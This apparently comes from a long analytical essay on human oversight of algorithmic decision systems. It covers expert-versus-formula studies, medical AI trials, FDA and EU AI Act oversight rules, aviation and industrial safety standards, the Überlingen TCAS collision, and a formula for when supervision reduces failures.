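A sceptic should accept as evidence a trial in which the people who will do the job supervise the program under their normal workload, and do clearly better than either they or the program would alone. The trial should report how often they catch the program's errors and how often they wrongly override it. It should give these results for each person, since an average can hide that some people always follow the program's advice and others always ignore it. It should also last for months, because Bainbridge's concern is what happens after people get used to the system.

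Supervisors' ability to catch errors is hardest to test when the program makes few of them. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, researchers need about 100,000 recommendations to see how supervisors handle 100 wrong ones. Researchers could plant errors to save time, but supervisors who meet one error in every 20 recommendations will probably be more alert than those who meet one in 1,000, so their catch rate would be higher in the trial than in service.

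Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, defenders of an arrangement should give it up if it meets their own conditions for time, training and authority and still does not reduce harm. Either side would also have to repeat the trial when the program changes. A new version that makes fewer errors could lower the share that supervisors catch, because they would have less reason to look.

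## The case for letting measured performance decide who has the last word

Sceptics want a trial before anyone relies on a supervisor. Some people would go further and let the trial decide whether to have a supervisor at all. They would compare the program alone, the person alone and the two together, and use whichever harms the fewest people. On this view, being able to analyse the program or having a person sign off on the decision has no value in itself.

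### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl asked in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) whether experts or formulas make better predictions about people. By then, about twenty studies had compared them. In one, from 1943, Theodore Sarbin used a formula to predict the first-term grades of 162 university students from their school rank and one aptitude test score. The university's counsellors also had further tests and an interview, but the formula did slightly better. The counsellors had given too much weight to the rank and the score, and had made no systematic use of the other information.

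*Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, recounts his reply to psychologists who called the contest between clinicians and formulas artificial. He argued that it was real. If a formula predicts that a patient will become violent and the psychiatrist disagrees, the hospital can act on only one of the two predictions.

Even crude formulas can predict well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) used graduate students' entrance test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous university to predict how the staff of their psychology department would later rate them. A formula with statistically fitted weights correlated 0.38 with the ratings, while the admissions committee's judgements correlated 0.19. When Dawes put the three facts on a common scale and added them up, the correlation rose to 0.48.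 Fitted weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes advised having at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact before trusting them.

Suppose that one applicant has a test score of 750 and average grades of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants scored between 500 and 800 on the test and had grades between 3.0 and 4.0. The first applicant is 0.83 of the way up the test range and 0.30 of the way up the grade range, for a total of 1.13. The second is at 0.60 and 0.70, for a total of 1.30, and so ranks higher. Few people could do this reliably in their heads for hundreds of files.

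Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. The doctors' overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

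*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covers 136 comparisons of experts with formulas in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes defer to a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve".

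#### What the comparisons left out

The Oregon result is weaker than it looks. Only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that Dawes could use, and the committee had already rejected the applicants it thought worst, which makes its judgement harder to assess. More generally, these studies tested predictions of whether a student would do well or a patient would relapse. They rarely covered decisions that someone had to make within minutes, with incomplete information and several possible actions.

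Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's result applies only when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and predictions are judged on average. Under these conditions, a formula has a built-in advantage. Suppose that 1,000 patients have identical records and 700 of them will recover. A formula that predicts recovery for all of them is right 700 times. A doctor with no other information who predicts recovery for a share *r* of them is right, on average, 700*r* + 300(1 − *r*) times. If she predicts recovery for 70 per cent, she is right about 580 times. She can beat the formula only if she knows something that the records leave out.

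Meehl gave an example of such knowledge. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he goes most weeks, but an expert learns that he has just broken his leg. She should overrule the formula. However, an expert who sees a "broken leg" in every third case will do worse than the formula, and only a record of an expert's past overrides can show whether they improve on its predictions.

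The comparisons must also weigh errors by the harm they do. In medicine, formulas and doctors often differ mainly in how readily they suspect a disease, according to *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015). Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. A formula misses two of them and sends 200 other patients for unnecessary tests, while doctors miss eight and send 60. The formula makes 202 errors and the doctors make 68, but if missing a heart attack does as much harm as 100 unnecessary tests, the formula's errors do less than half as much harm as the doctors'.

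### Holding machines to a stricter standard

People often prefer a human decision even when a machine makes better ones. Woods's law review article *Robophobia* collects examples from medicine, courts, warfare and transport. In several studies, patients chose a human doctor even after researchers told them the computer was more accurate. In other experiments, people who saw a mistake lost confidence much faster in an algorithm than in a person.

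Woods wants regulators to ask what would happen without the machine. A vaccine has risks, but refusing it leaves a child exposed to the disease. By the same reasoning, he thinks regulators should sometimes exclude people from a decision if their interference makes a good system worse. He does not favour machines as such, and accepts that people can also trust them too much.

He asks a good question but does not always answer it carefully. He notes that Arizona stopped Uber's trials after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, while human drivers killed about a thousand people there that year without prompting a similar response. Comparing these totals is misleading because human drivers covered far more miles. There is roughly one death for every 90 million miles driven on American roads, and Uber's test cars had covered only a few million. A single death cannot establish a rate, but Uber had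 no record showing that its cars were safer than human drivers.

Woods also reports Tesla's figure of one accident per 3.34 million miles with its driver assistance switched on, compared with one crash per 492,000 miles for American cars in general. A person was supervising each Tesla, so the figures do not compare people with machines. The Teslas were also newer than the average car, and drivers tend to use such features on motorways, where crashes are less frequent. Woods concedes in a note that he lacked the figures for a fairer comparison.

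His most controversial proposal is to accept machines that are still worse than people if they will soon be much better. Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and that driverless cars would kill 120 a year at first and 50 a year once they had improved. If the improvement took two years, the cars would kill 40 more people than human drivers would have in that time, but would save more than that in the following year. If it took ten years, they would kill 200 more, and would need another four years to save as many. The decision then depends on a forecast rather than on measured performance.

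### When a better tool makes things worse

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) also judge algorithms against people, but they set a higher standard. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, they argue that, except in special circumstances, decision tools should not be used for safety-critical decisions unless they are significantly "better than human". They reason that a supervisor becomes less vigilant as the tool becomes more reliable, so she is more likely to miss the errors that remain.

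An improvement can do harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose a doctor working alone makes eight dangerous mistakes in 1,000 cases.

| Program | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share the doctor catches | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Good | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Excellent | 2 | 0% | 2 |

The good program makes a fifth as many errors as the poor one, but twice as many get past the doctor. She would have to catch at least 75 per cent of the good program's errors to let through as few as she did with the poor one. With the excellent program she catches none, yet patients are safest, because however complacent she is, she can't let through more errors than the program makes.

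Zerilli and colleagues base this on reviews of research in aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control. They did not measure how quickly doctors become less vigilant as a program improves. Measuring that requires experiments that deliberately include wrong advice. If the doctor in the example still caught 80 per cent of the good program's errors, only four would reach patients and the improvement would be worthwhile.

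#### What "better than human" means

Zerilli and colleagues use "better than human" almost interchangeably with "near perfect", but these are different standards. One of their examples is a program that predicted 75 per cent of the US Supreme Court's rulings correctly, compared with 60 per cent for a group of legal experts. In 1,000 cases, the program would make 250 errors and the experts 400. Experts who simply copied the program would make fewer errors than before, but they would miss all 250 of the program's errors, many of which an alert expert might have caught.

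A program that makes fewer harmful errors than a person is an improvement even if nobody checks it, provided that nobody wrongly overrides it. The case for letting measured performance decide who has the last word requires only that the program meet this standard. To claim that complacency no longer matters, one would have to show that the program is nearly perfect, because only then is it unimportant whether anyone checks.

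The special circumstances include cases where a tool is too unreliable for people to trust it much but draws on information they lack, such as patterns in a very large database. The person then works on the whole question and treats the tool's answer as one more piece of evidence. Zerilli and colleagues warn that this arrangement can become dangerous as the tool improves, because users may gradually stop thinking for themselves.

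#### Dividing the task

Their preferred solution is to split a decision into parts. The program handles only the parts at which it is much better than people, and nobody checks its work on them. In many cases the person should not see the program's output for those parts, because people who can adjust such results tend to introduce errors. The person gives full attention to the remaining parts. Person and program should hand work back and forth only where they are about equally good, which also keeps the person in practice.

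Automating a small part does not by itself solve the problem. If the program handling that part is merely good, the person still has to monitor it, and she monitors less well when she has other work to do.

New Zealand's accident insurer, which receives about two million claims a year and accepts 96 per cent of them, planned a system along these lines. A program checks that a claim is complete, sorts it by type of accident, and estimates how complex it is and how likely it is to merit acceptance. The program can approve a claim or pass it to staff but cannot reject one, so the worst it can do to an injured person is delay the claim. However, the insurer may pay some claims it should have refused.

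This design is harder to copy in medicine, where there may be no harmless answer. A program that could only clear scans as normal would save radiologists work, but each tumour it missed could kill someone. One that could only order an extra test would be closer to the insurer's design, if the test carried little risk.

### Programs, doctors and both together

Recent medical trials have compared the arrangements directly. Most use written cases, so researchers can give everyone the same problem and mark the answers against a prepared scheme.

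In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through five cases using conventional resources, either alone or with the language model GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about one point higher than the doctors who used it, which was well within the margin of error. As in Everett and colleagues' trial, the program helped the doctors, but there is no good evidence that they improved on its performance.

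People without medical training may gain nothing from a program that does very well alone. For *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public written descriptions of medical problems. When language models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Participants who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. A hospital that tested only the models would have greatly overestimated their usefulness to these people. However, the participants were not trained supervisors, and they had to decide what to tell the model.

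*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathers 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person. This supports Woods's suggestion that a person can spoil a good program's results, but it does not support a general rule that partial automation is worse than none.

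#### Real patients

In a clinic, someone has to obtain the facts that a written case supplies, often from a patient who is confused, frightened or unable to speak. Good results on written cases are therefore weak evidence about who should decide with real patients.

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) examined 461 online visits to an urgent-care service in Los Angeles. A program questioned each patient and made recommendations, which a doctor could consult before deciding. Experienced doctors later rated 77 per cent of the program's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67 per cent of the treating doctors' decisions. They judged 2.8 per cent of the recommendations and 4.6 per cent of the decisions potentially harmful.

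This study has serious weaknesses as evidence for giving the program the last word. The raters knew which recommendations came from the program, and nobody knows whether the treating doctors had read them. The researchers included only visits in which the program was confident enough to make a recommendation. The study had no comparison group of doctors working without the program, and the company that makes the program funded the research.

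An older Swedish study had a firmer standard, because biopsies confirmed the cancers. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and a program examine the mammograms of 55,581 women. The two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the program found 261, the program alone found 246, and all three together found 269. Radiologists and the program found more cancers together than either did without the other, presumably because they missed different ones. But the program worked alone only in the first reading, since radiologists discussed every suspicious mammogram before they recalled a woman for tests. The study also could not count cancers that all three missed.

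### Objections to deciding by results

Measured averages can miss rare disasters. Suppose that operators of a chemical plant cause ten deaths a year, and that a program would cause none except in an accident that killed 300 people once every 20 years on average. The program would average 15 deaths a year, yet a ten-year trial would have about a 60 per cent chance of recording none. A program can also repeat one mistake in every hospital that uses it, as Woods acknowledges, whereas doctors' mistakes are more varied. Defenders of measurement can count near misses and give more weight to large accidents. They can also restrict the program to limits that engineers have checked, but they would then be relying on analysis for risks that no trial could be long enough to measure.

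Trial results can also go out of date when a new disease appears, a different scanner is used or the program is updated. This is a reason to keep measuring performance and to decide beforehand who takes over when it drops. It doesn't justify trusting people by default, because their experience goes out of date too.

Another difficulty is that the standard of correctness may itself be human opinion. In the Oregon study, Dawes predicted what professors would think of students, not how good the students were. The Los Angeles raters were doctors judging other doctors. A program that imitates common medical opinion could score well on such a test and still repeat that opinion's mistakes. Survival or a biopsy result is a better standard when available, but survival can mislead when it depends on treatment, as in the pneumonia data that made asthma look protective.

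A lower death toll can also hide an unfair distribution of deaths. Woods accepts that society might reasonably reject driverless cars that reduced deaths overall but increased them in one group. Researchers can report results for each group, but regulators cannot determine by measurement how many lives saved in one group would justify a death in another.

Finally, someone must answer for the result. If a program has the last word and a patient dies, no doctor made the decision the family wants to question. Defenders can reply that the hospital chose the arrangement and should answer for that choice, as it does for its other equipment. A doctor's signature adds little if she could not have recognised the error. An insurer can also compensate injured people without anyone being found at fault, as New Zealand's does. But compensation does not explain what went wrong, and a hospital with good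 average results may feel less pressure to find out.

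## Where advice ends and control begins

A rule about who makes the final decision is useful only if people can tell who is making it. If a doctor approves every recommendation within seconds, the product is advisory in name only. Regulators in medicine, aviation and industry have drawn the line between advice and control in different places.

### American medicine: reviewing the basis of a recommendation

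In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support programs out of the legal definition of a device, so their developers can sell them without FDA review. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, both by law firms, set out the criteria. A program must meet all four:

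- It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or measuring equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, or supports such recommendations.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, the intention being that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

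The first criterion alone decides many cases. Under it, a program that looks for tumours in scans is a device, however carefully a radiologist checks its findings. The fourth criterion is meant to separate advice from control.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the criteria. This guidance is not binding. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier, which had replaced a version from 2022.

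#### Opaque models

The fourth criterion does not expressly require a model that people can read in full. According to CITI Program, FDA recommends that the software or its label explain in plain language who should use it, for which patients and with what inputs. It should also summarise how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and whether their data represent the intended patients. Each output should mention missing or odd inputs and the facts about the patient that affected the result.

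The developer of an opaque model could supply most of this. But a doctor can learn from a validation summary only how often the model is right, not why it recommends a particular drug for her patient. An added tool might offer a reason, but as Rudin objects, that explanation may not match what the model did. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a law firm's reading of the guidance, advises companies to expect regulation as a device if their software obscures its logic. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the new guidance does not address, which leaves the developer of a medical language model with little direction.

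#### Urgent decisions

In 2022, FDA treated support for time-critical decisions as a failure of the third criterion. In its 2026 guidance, FDA considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead, reasoning that a professional in a hurry may be unable to review anything. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* explains that FDA thinks automation bias is more likely when people have too little time to consider other information. According to National Law Review, the agency will also consider the software's level of automation.

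Whether a program advises or controls depends partly on how much time its user has to check the recommendation. Suppose a program recommends one of three drugs for high blood pressure and shows the readings, kidney tests and published guidelines behind its choice. A doctor who will see the patient again next week can check all of them, but a doctor in an emergency department with two minutes to act cannot, even though the program and its explanation are the same.

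The move changes less than it seems to. A program that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is still a device, according to an FDA example quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. FDA still has not defined "time-critical", as Covington points out, so a developer whose program gives a doctor an hour or two cannot be sure whether it counts as a device.

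#### Intended review and actual review

The test's main weakness is that it depends on what the developer intends and makes possible. If a doctor sees 30 patients in a morning and each explanation takes three minutes to read, reading them all would take an hour and a half, so she will probably read few. The program still qualifies for the exemption, though neither FDA nor the doctor has examined most of its recommendations. Even a doctor who reads the explanations may miss errors, as the apartment-price experiment suggested.

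### The European Union: Article 14 duty by duty

The Cures Act can exempt software from regulation because its role is advisory, whereas the European Union's AI Act generally covers such software. The AI Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, for example because they only prepare a file for someone else to assess. But a system that recommends what to do in one of the Act's high-risk areas will usually count as high-risk, and Article 14 then requires human oversight.

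The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Approving recommendations without reading them is arguably such misuse. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

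The Article then lists what the provider must enable the supervisor to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For the assistant that advises grid controllers, the duties would work roughly as follows:

- **Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies.** The controller should know, for instance, that nobody tested the assistant on ice storms.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Article mentions systems that give people information or recommendations as a particular concern.
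- **Interpret the output correctly.** If "90 per cent" appears beside a recommendation, she should know whether it is the chance that the action will work or something else.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all.** She must be able to refuse in any particular situation, though the Article does not mention what refusing may cost her.
- **Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.** She can switch off an assistant that only advises. For a program that runs the grid directly, the provider would have to find a safe state first, because the grid itself cannot just stop.

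A further duty covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This is the only duty in Article 14 that requires a check to take place, since the others require only that someone be able to make one.

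*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias and finds that the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many recommendations each controller must handle in a shift. Even a controller who is fully aware of the bias can miss an error.

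Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that the controller has an override button, but would need an experiment to show that she presses it when the advice is wrong. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require evidence from outside the system or reports from deployers on how often supervisors overrule its advice.

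None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet, because amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and safety components of the electricity supply. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, which are listed in Annex I.

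### Aviation: four levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI into four levels by its relationship with its user. EASA (2026) summarised them in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. The last column applies each level to an imaginary engine aid.

| Level | What the AI does | Engine aid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Filters sensor data for storage |
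| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Recommends shutting down engine 2 |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Shuts the engine down while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Shuts the engine down on an aircraft with no pilot |

An advisory system belongs at level 1. EASA's rulemaking has so far concentrated on levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reported in *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper for comment. EASA explains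 that the draft extends its guidance to level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent.

The agency warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It proposes a similar principle for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without verifying it, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. For example, a maintenance company could use an unproven program to suggest where cracks might be if its engineers still inspected the whole wing. The same program would need qualification if they inspected only the places it marked.

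### Industry: inside or outside the safety function

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, is organised around safety functions. A safety function is an action that keeps equipment safe or makes it safe again, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure is too high. Engineers assign each function one of four integrity levels. For functions that rarely have to act, level 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, while level 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

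Under the standard, a person can be part of a safety-related system, for example by acting on information from a computer. If a screen displays an instruction to close the fuel valve, and the plant depends on the operator following it, the screen is part of the safety function. Engineers must provide the same evidence for it whether or not it is called advisory.

The 2010 edition has little on AI. Its tables of software techniques mark AI fault correction as "not recommended" at integrity levels 2 to 4, so engineers who use it at those levels should justify their choice. The entry does not cover neural networks used for other tasks, but these face a more general difficulty because the standard expects engineers to specify what software must do and verify that it does.

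ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, offers guidance on this problem but no binding requirements. It classifies AI first by where it sits:

- At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system while it operates. The report separates AI that can make automatic decisions there from AI that cannot.
- At level B, engineers use the AI only to develop the system.
- At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
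- At level D, the AI is outside and separated well enough to have no effect on it.

It then classifies the technology by how well engineers can assure it. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not sufficient for class II, but engineers can identify other methods that would give enough assurance. They know of no such methods for class III.

Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose a chemical reactor needs its independent shutdown system once a year, and the system fails once in 1,000 demands. An accident is then expected once in 1,000 years. A program that sets the temperature for the best yield might run the reactor so close to its limit that it needs shutting down 20 times a year. Accidents would then be expected about once in 50 years, even though the program is not part of the safety function. The result would be the same if the program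 only recommended a temperature and the operator always entered it.

### Überlingen: two sources of instructions

A collision over southern Germany shows that clear rules may have to take away a supervisor's freedom to refuse an algorithm's advice. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with a crew of two were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders, the radio traffic and the memory of the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer.

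Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. One controller was handling all of its airspace while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was working at two screens and focusing mostly on a delayed airliner approaching Friedrichshafen. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode, and he did not know that this removed the visual warning of conflicts. They had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich but could not get through.

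Both aircraft carried TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that preceded ACAS X. TCAS first warns the crew of nearby traffic, which they should look for without manoeuvring. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate these instructions, so when one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend".

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
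|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot begins to descend; TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
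| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster, and the captain complies |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not notice |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew received the controller's instruction to descend and the TCAS instruction to climb at almost the same time. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out the TCAS instruction. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. "Descend?" the copilot asked. The pilot at the controls pulled the column back for a few seconds, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend, which ended the discussion, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The controller also said the other aircraft was at two o'clock, to the right,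 when it was at ten o'clock, to the left. The pilot started to pull up only five seconds before the collision.

The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the first warning came, because his copilot had just gone to the lavatory. He followed TCAS at once. The copilot returned and helped report the descent, but the first part of the message was garbled and the rest came at the same time as a call from the airliner approaching Friedrichshafen. The controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend and had turned back to that airliner. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

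The planes collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The controller had instructed only the Tupolev, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed more than 1,000 feet below it. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended.

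TCAS could not correct the mistake. It can reverse its instructions only if, among other conditions, the aircraft now told to climb is already more than 100 feet above the other. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in height.

#### Why the crews chose differently

The rules of the time supported the instructor's choice as well as the captain's. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) described TCAS as an aid and left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. A separate ICAO document warned pilots not to manoeuvre against an advisory, but the warning was in an annex of mainly technical specifications. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as one of the main protections against collisions, and one of its tables listed the response to "climb" as a recommendation. But the manual also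 prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to TCAS.

The two crews had also trained differently. The Boeing's pilots had practised these manoeuvres in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had passed a TCAS course, but their airline had no suitable simulator, and none of its pilots had ever had to follow a real advisory.

The danger was already known when the aircraft collided. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, was still preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which described an earlier incident in which a controller's instruction had contradicted TCAS.

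#### How the advice became binding

Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller tells them. ICAO's procedures now require this. The European rule is SERA.11014, and CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* gives the British text. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if the controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

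The rule also limits the authority of TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 22* reminds pilots that the controller's instructions remain binding until TCAS issues a resolution advisory. A traffic warning alone does not entitle them to turn or climb.

There are good reasons for taking away the pilots' choice. The system assumes that they respond within five seconds, which is too short to investigate a disagreement. They also seldom have better evidence than TCAS. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights, but nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's height against a dark sky, and a pilot who sees an aircraft may be looking at the wrong one. Controllers' radar updates more slowly than TCAS, as FlightGlobal reported. BFU concluded that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

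The strongest reason for requiring pilots to follow TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, is that the two crews depend on each other. If a pilot descends after a TCAS instruction to climb, she may hit the other aircraft, whose crew are correctly following their own instruction to descend. A doctor who refuses a recommendation for one patient does not usually make the advice given to another doctor dangerous.

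The pilot now mostly carries out the computer's instructions. Airbus has since developed an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre itself, which is a small step from the present rule. Engineers should therefore demand the same evidence for the advice as for an automatic control system. The proofs for ACAS X are evidence of that kind.

Not every pilot followed the advice after it became binding. Learmount reported a later near miss in which the pilot of a Boeing 767 climbed on a controller's instruction although TCAS had told him to descend. The other crew followed TCAS and also climbed, and the aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically. EASA's *SIB 2013-11R1* warns that crews could read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they see outside.

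### Military targeting

In military targeting, people can have to approve so many targets so quickly that their approval becomes a formality. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the magazine, the army had found that about one in ten of the program's identifications was wrong. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, including some 3,700 mistakes at that error rate. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that such systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot fully check either account,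 but if the officers' account is right, human approval was not much of a safeguard, even if the rules required an independent examination.

### A practical test

These cases suggest four questions for deciding whether a system is advisory in practice. The first three overlap with the seven conditions for confining an algorithm to advice. The fourth is about what people do once they have the system.

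- **Does the person have time to check the advice and still do something else?** The answer should come from the busiest hour of normal work, not from a demonstration.
- **Does she have independent evidence that could show the advice to be wrong?** A view of the Boeing's lights was independent, but it was not good enough to judge height.
- **Is she free to refuse?** A rule, a reprimand or another person's reliance on her obedience can each remove that freedom.
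- **How often does she refuse?** The organisation should count refusals and compare them with the number of errors that it later finds.

| | Blood-pressure program | TCAS | Lavender, as the officers described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Days | About five seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Independent evidence | Patient's records and guidelines | Seldom as good as the system's | Little that they used |
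| Freedom to refuse | Yes | Only if obeying would endanger the aircraft | Formally, yes |
| Refusals | The clinic can count them | Some, against the rules | No published count |

The number of recommendations a supervisor refuses limits the share of errors she can have caught. Suppose that a program gives 1,000 recommendations, that later checks find 20 of them wrong, and that the supervisor refused four. Even if all four were wrong, she caught only 20 per cent of the errors, and she caught fewer if some of the four were correct. A high number of refusals proves less, since she could be refusing correct recommendations, but it does show that she is making decisions, as the expert who reviewed the VAX configurations clearly was.

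A low count is harder to interpret. If the program is almost always right, a careful supervisor will rarely refuse its advice, but a supervisor who has stopped checking the advice will rarely refuse it either. The answers to the first three questions help to distinguish the two. A supervisor who has plenty of time, good evidence and no reason to fear refusing may be receiving good advice. If she lacks time and evidence and has reason to fear refusing, the program is probably in control.

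An organisation whose system fails the test can give the supervisor what she lacks, for example by sending her fewer recommendations. Or it can accept that the system controls the outcome and require the same evidence it would require of an automatic system, as aviation did with TCAS.

The test applies to each use of a system rather than to the whole product. The same recommendation from a power grid assistant may pass if it arrives early enough for the operator to check, but fail if it arrives five minutes later.

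## How much a supervisor can reduce failures

Counting a supervisor's refusals shows whether she is making decisions, but not whether those decisions make anyone safer. She corrects some of the program's errors and adds some of her own, and which effect is larger depends partly on how often the program is wrong.

### The break-even condition

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as whether to call a patient back for tests. Let *m* be the program's error rate, *c* the supervisor's catch rate and *o* her wrongful override rate. The final decision can be wrong because the program made an error that she missed, which happens in a share *m*(1 − *c*) of all cases. It can also be wrong because she overruled correct advice, which happens in a share (1 − *m*)*o*. Adding the two gives

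failure rate = *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*o*

Without her, the failure rate would be *m*. She removes *mc* and adds (1 − *m*)*o*, so supervision helps only if

*mc* > (1 − *m*)*o*

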